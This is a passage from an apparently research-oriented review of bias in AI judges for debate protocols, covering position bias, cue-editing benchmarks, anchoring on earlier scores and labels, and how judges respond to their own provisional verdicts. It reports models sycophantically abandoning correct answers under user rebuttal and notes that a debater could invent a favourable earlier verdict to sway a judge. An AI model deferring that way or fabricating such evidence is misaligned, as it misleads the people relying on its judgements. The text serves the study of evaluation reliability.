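Difficulty matters more for debate because researchers want to use it on questions that the judge finds hard. The median share of verdicts that flipped after a swap rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. A swap test on ordinary chat questions therefore probably underestimates position bias in debates on hard questions, except for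 the strongest judges.

An upgraded judge still needs to be tested again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax M2. Stronger judges had less position and length bias but still had some. Of the upgrades from one model to the next, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement.

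### Changing other cues

Most cues are harder to change than order, because somebody has to edit the text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the editing with a framework called CALM. A judge's prompt contains an instruction, a question and one or more answers. CALM changes either the instruction or an answer and compares the new verdict with the original.

For some of its 12 tests, CALM adds a sentence to the instruction saying that 90% of people prefer one answer, or that the author of one answer loves pasta or belongs to a minority group. For others, GPT-4o rewrites an answer to make it longer without adding content, give it an emotional tone, or attach an invented book citation. CALM also swaps the order of the answers, reveals which model wrote each one, and inserts faulty reasoning into an answer to see whether the judge overlooks it. Ye and colleagues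 score nine tests, including all of these, with what they call the robustness rate, which is the same as the consistency rate defined above. They use "consistency rate" only for repeated runs with nothing changed.

The remaining three tests need other measures. One compares the judge's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning. Another compares the score a model gives its own answer with the scores other models give it. The last checks whether a score changes when the judge is told that an answer has been revised.

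Ye and colleagues tested six judges, all from 2024 or earlier. This table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same for four of them:

| Judge | Nothing changed | Order swapped | Invented citation | Author's identity | Majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 56.6% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 85.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 79.1% |
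| Claude-3.5 | 91.5% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts in the author-identity test, but it changed almost as many when nothing was altered (the "nothing changed" column), so most of those changes can't be attributed to the author's identity. Its drop for majority opinion is far too large to be chance. The last three tests used only 150 pairs each, and a rate near 85% on 150 pairs has a margin of error of about six points, so small differences mean little.

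A report of majority opinion, like an earlier verdict, can be evidence, but a judge that treats it as evidence should respond more strongly to 90% than to a bare majority. Ye and colleagues varied the percentage in the report and found that it made no significant difference, which is some reason to call the report's effect on the judge bias.

### Counting only verdicts that were right to begin with

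CALM's robustness rate doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a judge that switches from the worse answer to the better one is marked down as much as a judge that switches the other way. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses bias with error. They also reject CALM's test for overlooked reasoning mistakes, because a judge may miss a mistake through lack of ability rather than bias.

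Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, sorts 12 biases into four groups:

- superficial quality: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery of the user, emotional tone, and specific-sounding details
- context: a claim about majority opinion, and the phrase "wait, wait, wait… let me think about it" inserted between the two answers, which makes the second look like a correction of the first
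- presentation: the position of the answers
- diversity: statements about the author's gender or race

Zhou and colleagues start with pairs of answers in which human annotators have marked the better one. For superficial quality, Gemini-2.0-Flash removes the cue from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, so a judge that relies on the cue will pick the worse answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro then judges each rewritten pair, and the researchers discard any pair where its choice disagrees with the human label. Of the initial 500 pairs for each bias, 291 remained for length and 397 for emotional tone.

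Their measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of correct verdicts that become incorrect after the edit:

$$\text{BSR}=\frac{\text{verdicts that go from correct to incorrect}}{\text{verdicts that were correct before the edit}}$$

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 3,112 correct verdicts on the original pairs and changed 1,087 of them to incorrect ones, which makes its rate about 35%. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges, including these:

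| Judge | Accuracy before the edit | BSR, all biases | Length | Formatting | Majority opinion | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
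| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the best judges available in late 2026, but they show that judges with nearly the same accuracy and overall rate can have different weaknesses. o4-mini is almost three times as sensitive to length as Claude-3.7-Sonnet, but less than half as sensitive to majority opinion. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates at the top of the table to reasoning ability. They also find that models trained specifically as judges, such as Prometheus, do worse than general-purpose ones. Size could explain part of that gap, because the specialised judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters.

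Even when only correct verdicts are counted, some will flip by chance. If the random judge from the first section, which is 80% accurate, judges 1,000 debates twice, about 160 of its 800 correct verdicts will become incorrect, giving it a Bias Sensitivity Rate of 20% without any bias. About 160 of its 200 incorrect verdicts will also become correct, so the flips balance. Zhou and colleagues therefore report flips in both directions and apply McNemar's test. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from correct to incorrect and only 118 from incorrect to correct, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet's counts were much closer, at 384 and 291.

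The position test is also limited because it always starts with the better answer first and then moves it to second. A judge that always picks the first answer is right every time before the swap and wrong every time after it, so its rate is 100%. A judge that always picks the second answer is never right before the swap, so its rate is undefined. The test is designed to catch a preference for the first answer and can miss a preference for the second, which Shi and colleagues found in several judges. It also inflates accuracy. For example, Qwen3-8B was right 86.4% of the time in this test before the swap, but only 72.5% on the length pairs.

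### Three ways these tests can mislead

A judge can be consistent but wrong. The length-favouring judge from the first section would get a perfect score on a swap test, because the longer speech stays longer in either position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated evaluations, even though it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and agreed with the correct answer on only 64.5% of JudgeBench items. Agreement among several judges is also only weak evidence that they are right, because judges can share the same preferences, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*. A test needs known correct answers to detect shared mistakes, and it needs to change each cue that might matter. Whether the judge's written explanation mentions the cue is a separate question.

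An edit meant to change only a cue may also change the quality of an answer. A mathematical solution rewritten in a frustrated tone may be harder to follow, and a judge would then be right to mark it down. One result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that this problem is real. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a reward model, which computes a score directly from the text instead of writing a verdict, so random word choice can't explain why its verdicts changed. After edits that should have pushed it toward errors, 288 of its correct verdicts became incorrect, but 243 incorrect ones became correct. Either the edits changed more than the cue, or the cue sometimes had the opposite of its expected effect. Having Gemini-2.5-Pro check the pairs reduces the risk, but it is an AI judge too. The researchers discard any pair in which a cue misleads it, so they may lose some of the cases most likely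 to mislead other judges.

Leaving the answers unedited avoids this problem but makes the result harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and it was below 0.011 for every judge. They did not lengthen any answers, so a judge could favour padding in weak answers without affecting the correlation noticeably. In Zhou and colleagues' pairs, the worse answer is padded, which is closer to what happens when a debater learns to win by writing more. The two studies used different judges and questions, so their results don't directly conflict, but the low correlations don't rule out length bias in debate.

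Finally, repeated calls on the same task are not independent evidence. Yagubyan collected 1,450 comparisons from each judge, but they covered only 29 tasks. If the comparisons were independent, GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate of 13.3% would have a margin of error of less than two points. Yagubyan's interval, which accounts for differences between tasks, runs from 7.7% to 19.4%. More calls would measure the judge's behavior on those tasks more precisely but reveal little about its behavior on others. The same applies to the 400 verdicts in the worked example, which come from 200 debates. If those debates covered only 20 questions, the experimenter should calculate the margin of error from the variation between questions.

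## Does a score from an earlier evaluation pull an AI judge's next score?

Experimenters test for anchoring by adding an earlier evaluation of an answer to the judge's prompt without changing the answer. Judges can also see earlier scores in ordinary use. In systems that improve a text over several drafts, a judge rejects a draft, a model revises it, and the judge may score the new draft with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues recreated this situation with eight judge models.

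### The same answer under three prompts

The judges scored one answer at a time from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote one answer for each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked it for competent but unexceptional work. The answers stayed the same throughout, and only the prompt around them changed:

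- The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and the scoring guidance.
- The revision prompt added a line stating that the answer was a revision.
- The full prompt added the revision line, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The prior score was always below the pass mark because, in a system like this, accepted answers are not evaluated again. Each judge received every prompt 100 times at each of four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

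This table compares the full prompt with the plain one:

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
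| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the effect on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B was small and their intervals barely exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling the tasks, so their width reflects the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 readings. All eight are older models, and the results don't show how the strongest judges of late 2026 would respond.

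A small change in score can greatly change the acceptance rate when scores are near the pass mark. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell almost four times as far as Gemma-2-9B's, but Gemma-2-9B's acceptance rate fell further. The changes in acceptance rate for the two larger Llama models are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Temperature had little effect, but the type of task mattered. The average drop was 0.338 points for factual questions, 0.322 for summaries and 0.282 for creative writing, compared with 0.047 for code review. Perhaps a judge can check code against more definite requirements, so the earlier score would influence it less. The experiment did not test this explanation, and another study, discussed below, found its largest effect in code review.

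Some of the drop could come from scores that were already near 5 and had little room to rise. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task whose average under the plain prompt was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227 points, so a lack of room to rise can't explain the whole effect.

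### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

If the earlier score works like the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a prior score of 1.0 should lead the judge to give a lower score than a prior score of 3.9 would. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with one creative-writing task that had shown a strong effect. They looked at the probability the model gave each digit when it wrote its score.

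Under the plain prompt, the model gave "5" a probability of 0.926 and "4" a probability of 0.074. Under the full prompt, the probability of "4" rose to 1.000 and that of "5" fell to 0.000, to three decimal places. These probabilities were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this pattern threshold-like because the presence of the metadata shifted the score almost regardless of the prior score's size.

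Only GPT-4.1 showed the pattern clearly. Llama-3.2-3B's average score dropped by 0.120, but its probability for "4" barely moved, from 0.995 to 0.977. The two larger Llama models hardly responded to the metadata, so we can conclude little from their scores not varying with the prior score.

Even for GPT-4.1, the evidence is mixed. Its average score under the full prompt was 4.358, so the model was using decimals, and a probe of the first digit cannot distinguish 4.1 from 4.6. The size of the earlier score did matter on one of the two GPT-4.1 tasks that the researchers examined closely, a summarisation task they used to test remedies. On that task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for every extra point in the prior score, so a prior score of 3.9 would produce a score about 0.8 points higher than a prior score of 1.0.

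Size also mattered for models that score images. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed "Rate this image as X/10" on 700 street photographs, with X ranging from 0 to 10, and asked six models to rate each photograph's visual appeal. The correlation between the printed number and the model's rating ranged from 0.35 to 0.79. Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the printed number as its rating when that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

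That wording is close to an instruction, so some of the effect may come from the models following an instruction. But three of the models' scores also followed the number when the text read "Another person rated this X/10". Of the four wordings, "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect and "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the weakest. On Gemma-4-E4B, the number alone ("X/10") had no significant effect.

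### Was it the score, and was the judge wrong to use it?

The full prompt in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment added a score, an attempt number and a differently arranged block of metadata, any of which could have made the judge stricter. The revision line alone lowered GPT-4.1's average on the creative-writing task from 5.00 to 4.80, about a third of the total drop. Isolating the score's effect would require the same block with an irrelevant number in place of the score, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control. They also did not test high prior scores. If a prior score of 5 also lowered the result, the cause would be something other than a pull towards the earlier score.

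Another objection is that some deference may have been reasonable, because nobody told these judges that the scores were random. An answer that has failed four times is probably worse than one that has never failed. But the prompt described the answer as a revision, so the earlier draft's score was weaker evidence about the new one. A judge using the score as evidence should also lower its own score less after a 3.9 than after a 1.0. GPT-4.1 made this distinction on the summarisation task, but its first-digit probabilities showed no sign of it on the creative-writing task.

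Kapetanovic and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a judgement stays independent when an earlier score is presented as genuine. They do not claim that the models knowingly follow random numbers. Their reply is fair for systems that treat each evaluation as a separate check, but it does not show how much of the effect was anchoring.

An experiment can separate anchoring from reasonable deference by changing the stated source of the number. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asks models for factual quantities and shows them a number 1.5 times too high or too low. One prompt attributes the number to a random-number generator and another attributes the same number to a reliable source. For each source, Jhang computes an anchoring index:

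$$\text{index}=\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor})-\ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor})-\ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

An anchoring index of 0 means the number has no effect on the model's estimates, and 1 means the estimates move as much as the number does. Suppose the true quantity is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400, and the model estimates 660 after the high anchor and 540 after the low one. The estimates differ by 120 and the anchors by 500, so the index is 0.24. This shift is hard to justify if the model was told that the number came from a random generator. A higher index when the number is attributed to a reliable source would show that the model gives some weight to where the number came from.

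Irrelevant numbers can affect language models. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied this effect in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using numerical multiple-choice questions in which one option corresponded to the anchor. They did not ask the models to evaluate answers, though.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

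Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels instead of scores, on 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns against its rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier AI classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge the cases again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the classifier's 222 errors when it saw no metadata, 22.97% when it saw only the revision line, and 11.26% when it also saw the classifier's wrong label. The revision line had almost no effect here, so the wrong label most likely caused the drop, although the attempt number could have contributed.

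These figures make deference look worse than it may be. Every label in this group was wrong, so relying on the labels could only hurt a judge's accuracy. Across all 441 cases, the earlier classifier was right 49.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 without metadata was right 48.8% of the time (48 of the 222 errors and 167 of the other 219 cases). The classifier was therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1. If the classifier's mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels, each label it gave would be 2-to-1 evidence for that label over either alternative. A judge that gave the label some weight would make fewer corrections in this group but might do better on the cases the classifier had got right. The researchers did not test this, because they never showed GPT-4.1 the classifier's correct labels.

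For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without metadata, it changed 17 (10.18%) to the assigned wrong label. A few of these might have changed on any second reading, but overall agreement with the assigned label rose from 25 cases to 41. General strictness cannot easily explain a shift towards a randomly chosen label, so this result is better evidence of a pull towards an earlier verdict than the lower scores in the main experiment.

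### Do warnings and step-by-step reasoning help?

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other told it to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. They tested both on GPT-4.1, first with a single summarisation task:

| Prompt | Average score without metadata | Average score with metadata | Change |
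|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither addition reduced the drop. Step-by-step reasoning made it larger, but only because the average score without metadata went up. The average with metadata was almost the same as under the standard prompt.

When the judge was explicitly told to ignore the metadata, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the average score still fell by almost half a point. This drop is the clearest sign in the experiment that the judge gave the metadata undue weight, because after that instruction it had no good reason to treat the metadata as evidence. However, the result comes from one model and one task, and since the size of the prior score no longer mattered, the revision line or the attempt number may have caused the drop.

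The warning worked better on the compliance cases. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was as accurate when shown the randomly chosen wrong labels as it was without metadata (74.43%), and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to the assigned label. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 did. Accuracy fell by 5.48 percentage points with reasoning and 7.76 with the standard prompt, but the difference is too uncertain to show that reasoning helped.

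When GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's wrong label, each addition doubled the share of errors it corrected, from 11.26% under the standard prompt to 22.52%. Without the label, it corrected 36.94% with reasoning and 29.73% with the warning, so the label still prevented many corrections.

On the summarisation task, the warning increased the number of tokens by 6.2% and reasoning increased it by 17.7%. The warning adds few enough tokens to be worth trying, but it worked in one setting and failed in the other, so anyone using it has to test it on the judge's actual task.

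### When the earlier verdicts are about other items

A judge may also see verdicts on other items, either because it works through a batch in one conversation or because a system retrieves similar past cases. This can be useful. For example, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that gives the judge a scored example from the same category to keep its scale steady. But earlier items can also shift later judgements, either towards the earlier item or verdict, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from it, which they call contrast.

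An early experiment on AI judges mostly found contrast. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models rate each document in a batch from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The later documents always had a true rating of 2, while the earlier ones were either all irrelevant or all highly relevant. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave the later documents an average of 1.85 after four irrelevant documents and 1.01 after four highly relevant ones.

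Human assessors show the same tendency, known as threshold priming, in which good early documents raise the standard for later ones. One exception among the four models, all now old, was Llama-2-70B, which showed a slight opposite effect when the batch had eight early and eight later documents.

A batch like this combines two influences, the content of the earlier items and the ratings the model gives them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They had models approve or deny refunds, warranty repairs and similar requests under written policies. Each prompt contained three past cases that closely resembled the new request. They kept the new request the same and changed either the facts of the past cases or the decisions recorded for them.

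One customer, for example, wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update had removed its advertised co-op mode. The policy guaranteed a refund only within 14 days and under two hours of play, but allowed discretion in other cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash denied the refund in all six tries when the three past cases were marked "DENY", and approved it in all six when the same cases were marked "APPROVE".

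Across 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, its approval rates were as follows:

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past facts favour approval | Past facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions on past cases from "DENY" to "APPROVE" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average, an assimilation effect. When the prompt showed no decisions, the facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, with cases that deserved approval lowering the approval rate by 26.2 points compared with cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points.

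In a real archive, most decisions match the facts, so the two effects partly cancel. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after past cases that deserved and received approval, and 28.7% after cases that deserved and received denial. The difference is only 15.4 points, so an experimenter who tested only correctly labelled cases would miss most of the earlier cases' influence.

The effect of the facts could reflect good reasoning rather than bias. Comparing a customer who played for three hours with three who played for less than two makes it easier to see that the first customer fails a condition the others met. Yao and colleagues tested this explanation by having three people judge 40 of the requests. If the judge were correctly noticing a decisive weakness, the facts should lower approval mainly for requests that people would deny. Approval fell by about the same amount for requests that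 people would approve (24.6 points) and requests they would deny (23.3 points). The difference between these figures is very uncertain because only 39 requests were usable. Still, the result suggests that the comparison pushed some decisions away from the human answer, either because the judge gave too much weight to an unmet condition or because good cases made it stricter in general.

The effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0 when the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts remained at 22.3 points. A sound judge would show some of this drop, because a decision on a nearly identical case is more relevant than one on a different case.

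Following an earlier decision is harmful when that decision is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore had a model decide each past case again from its facts before showing the case to the judge. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, this check removed most of the shift caused by deliberately reversing a quarter of the stored decisions. On their planned measure, which also counted the checking model's own mistakes, it removed an estimated 31 to 50%, short of their 70% goal.

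### A run of earlier answers in the same conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a long run of similar answers affects the next one. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. Each item came either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, but the effect of the earlier answers was more than twice as large on items where the model had been very unsure as on those where it had always given the same answer.

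Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty. In a smaller test on two models, the position of those items in the conversation made no difference. Code review showed the largest effect of the three subjects but the smallest in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, so AI judges are not reliably less affected when they judge code.

The direction of Temkit's effect is less clear than its existence. Temkit concludes that most models moved towards the answer that dominated the conversation. But its bias score is positive when a model moves towards that answer, and the score averaged −0.113 after mostly "no" answers, which means the models moved away from "no" on average. A follow-up on code review with two small models also found movement away from "no". GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "yes" started at 13% and rose after both kinds of history, including the one full of "no" answers.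 Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest why the direction of the effect might be hard to predict. In Temkit's histories, bad code received "no" and good code received "yes", so the earlier answers and the quality of the earlier items could have moved the judge in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, in which DeepSeek decided three clear cases before a difficult one. Approval was 9.4 points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the uncertainty was too large to establish either direction.

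Much of the effect Temkit found came from having earlier evaluations in the conversation, whatever their answers. An evenly split history changed verdicts almost as much as a mostly negative one. When Temkit replaced the evaluations with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift was about four times smaller for GPT-4.1 Nano and 2.5 times smaller for Llama 3.2 3B. Temkit's simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every item, which costs more but removes the history.

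### What would carry over to a debate?

None of these experiments involved debaters. A debate judge has to choose between two sides, so if an earlier score makes the judge equally strict with both, the winner may not change. The lower scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment are therefore weak evidence about debate. A score attached to only one debater's answer would be more likely to bias the verdict, because it could change how the judge sees one side relative to the other.

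The randomly assigned compliance labels are more relevant because the judge moved towards a particular earlier verdict. A note saying that another evaluator had chosen Alice could affect a debate judge in the same way. How a judge responds to its own earlier verdict is a separate question.

Verdicts on other debates probably affect a judge most when the debates are similar. A training run may produce many debates on the same question, so a judge shown earlier ones would see near-copies of the debate it is scoring. Recorded decisions had the strongest effect on DeepSeek under that condition. The contents of the earlier debates could instead push the new score away from the earlier scores, since an adequate argument may look weak after several excellent ones. Temkit's results on uncertain items are also a concern for debates on hard questions.

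Opposing debaters could reduce the problem or make it worse. Bob could point out that the evaluator who chose Alice had never seen the decisive passage, which would give the judge a reason to discount the earlier verdict. Alice could keep reminding the judge of that verdict, or invent a favourable one if the protocol gives the judge no way to check its source.

An experimenter could measure the pull by having a judge read the same finished transcript with no earlier verdict, with a randomly assigned verdict for Alice, and with one for Bob. If Alice wins 60% of the time after a verdict for her and 45% after a verdict for Bob, changing the earlier verdict from Bob to Alice raises her win rate by 15 percentage points. Any general strictness caused by seeing an earlier verdict would be present in both conditions. Repeating the test but telling the judge that a coin toss decided the earlier verdict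 would show how much of the effect remains when the judge has no reason to defer to it.

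## Does an AI judge's own provisional verdict bind its final one?

In some protocols, an AI judge gives a provisional verdict so that the debaters can respond to its current view or the debate can end once that view stops changing. A judge that can still read the arguments should give this verdict almost no weight when making its final decision, but the verdict may influence it anyway.

The effect of a provisional verdict is hard to test on people, because nobody can make a juror forget having stated a view. A language model's only record of its provisional verdict is the text in front of it, so an experimenter can remove the verdict completely by deleting it from the text.

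### Showing a model its own first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They recorded its answer and the probability it assigned to that answer, then asked again with the first answer either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx".

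The second prompt also reported another model's answer and gave that model's accuracy as somewhere between 50% and 100%. This advice supported the first answer, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx". The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first. The 12% figure follows from the other figures.

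| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Supports the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposes the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The row without advice isolates the effect of seeing the first answer, since the model had learned nothing new. It still reversed about 12% of its answers when it couldn't see them, because of random word choice and the changed prompt, but it reversed none when it could. Its confidence in the first answer was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden, and 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. This is anchoring in the sense defined earlier, because the model's own answer contained no new evidence.

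Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its first answer. They used a task that the model always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it was evidently rereading the question. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors, despite otherwise making none on this task.

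The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. The model then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because the model gave it, not merely because it is visible. In the compliance cases in the previous section, by contrast, GPT-4.1 moved towards wrong labels from another classifier. The models and tasks were different, so a debate judge could be influenced by both its own answers and those of others. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their own visible answers on the latitude questions, but all of these models are now old.

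### Why the same model can also give in too easily

The 85% in the table points to the opposite weakness. Suppose the model gives its first answer a probability of *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the first answer become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

which favours the first answer whenever *p* is greater than *a*. A sound model should therefore keep any answer it trusts more than it trusts the adviser. Kumaran and colleagues measured how confident Gemma had to be, with its first answer hidden, before it kept that answer at least half the time:

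| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which a sound model keeps its answer | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Even when the prompt described the adviser as right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, the model usually switched its answer if it was less than 77% sure. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only about 1.1 times as much.

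Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied opposition that came with reasons. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a different answer and its reasoning from another model. In one setup, a user offered the opposing answer and reasoning as a rebuttal in the next turn. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side in a single prompt and had to pick the more accurate one.

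On average, models adopted the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time after a rebuttal and 43.6% in the side-by-side comparison. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 80.3% of its correct answers when a user rebutted them, but 43.4% in the comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o-mini instead adopted the challenger's answer more often in the comparison. Some of this switching was useful, because every model gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers lost by 21.1 percentage points after a rebuttal and 24.6 points in the comparison.

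A user could also succeed without giving any reasons. A casual statement that the answer should be C, for example, won 84.5% of the time, while a formally worded prompt that gave only the other answer won 24.1%. Unlike the casual prompt, the formal one told the model to consider its own earlier analysis, so tone may not explain the whole gap.

These results are compatible with Gemma's reluctance to change visible answers, because the two studies varied different things. Kumaran and colleagues varied whether the model could see its own answer. Kim and Khashabi always showed the model its answer and varied whether the opposition came from a user. A visible answer can therefore make a model too confident while an objection makes it too doubtful, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. When Gemma faced opposing advice with its answer hidden, its confidence in that answer was 30 points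 too low. When the answer was visible, its confidence was about 9 points too high, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the excessive doubt may come from training on human preferences, which can make models too deferential.

Whichever side the judge provisionally favours, the other debater has been assigned to object. The existence of an objection is therefore not evidence, and only its content should count. A judge would help the debater who is behind if it gave too much weight to being contradicted, and the one who is ahead if it gave too much weight to its own visible verdict.

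### What happens when a critic attacks the verdict

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a form of debate among judges. A judge scored two answers and explained its scores. A critic then criticised the judgement and gave its own assessment, and the judge defended or revised its verdict. This continued for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict was final.

The researchers ran a swap test on the whole procedure. These are some of the consistency rates on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench:

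| Judge | Critic | Before criticism | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Same model | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.702 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.617 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Same model | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Same model | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
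| Llama-3.3-70B | Same model | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.727 |

Most of the drop in consistency came in the first round, and later rounds reversed little of it. Consistency also fell when the researchers lengthened one of the answers or added a claim about majority opinion. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the judge's biases.

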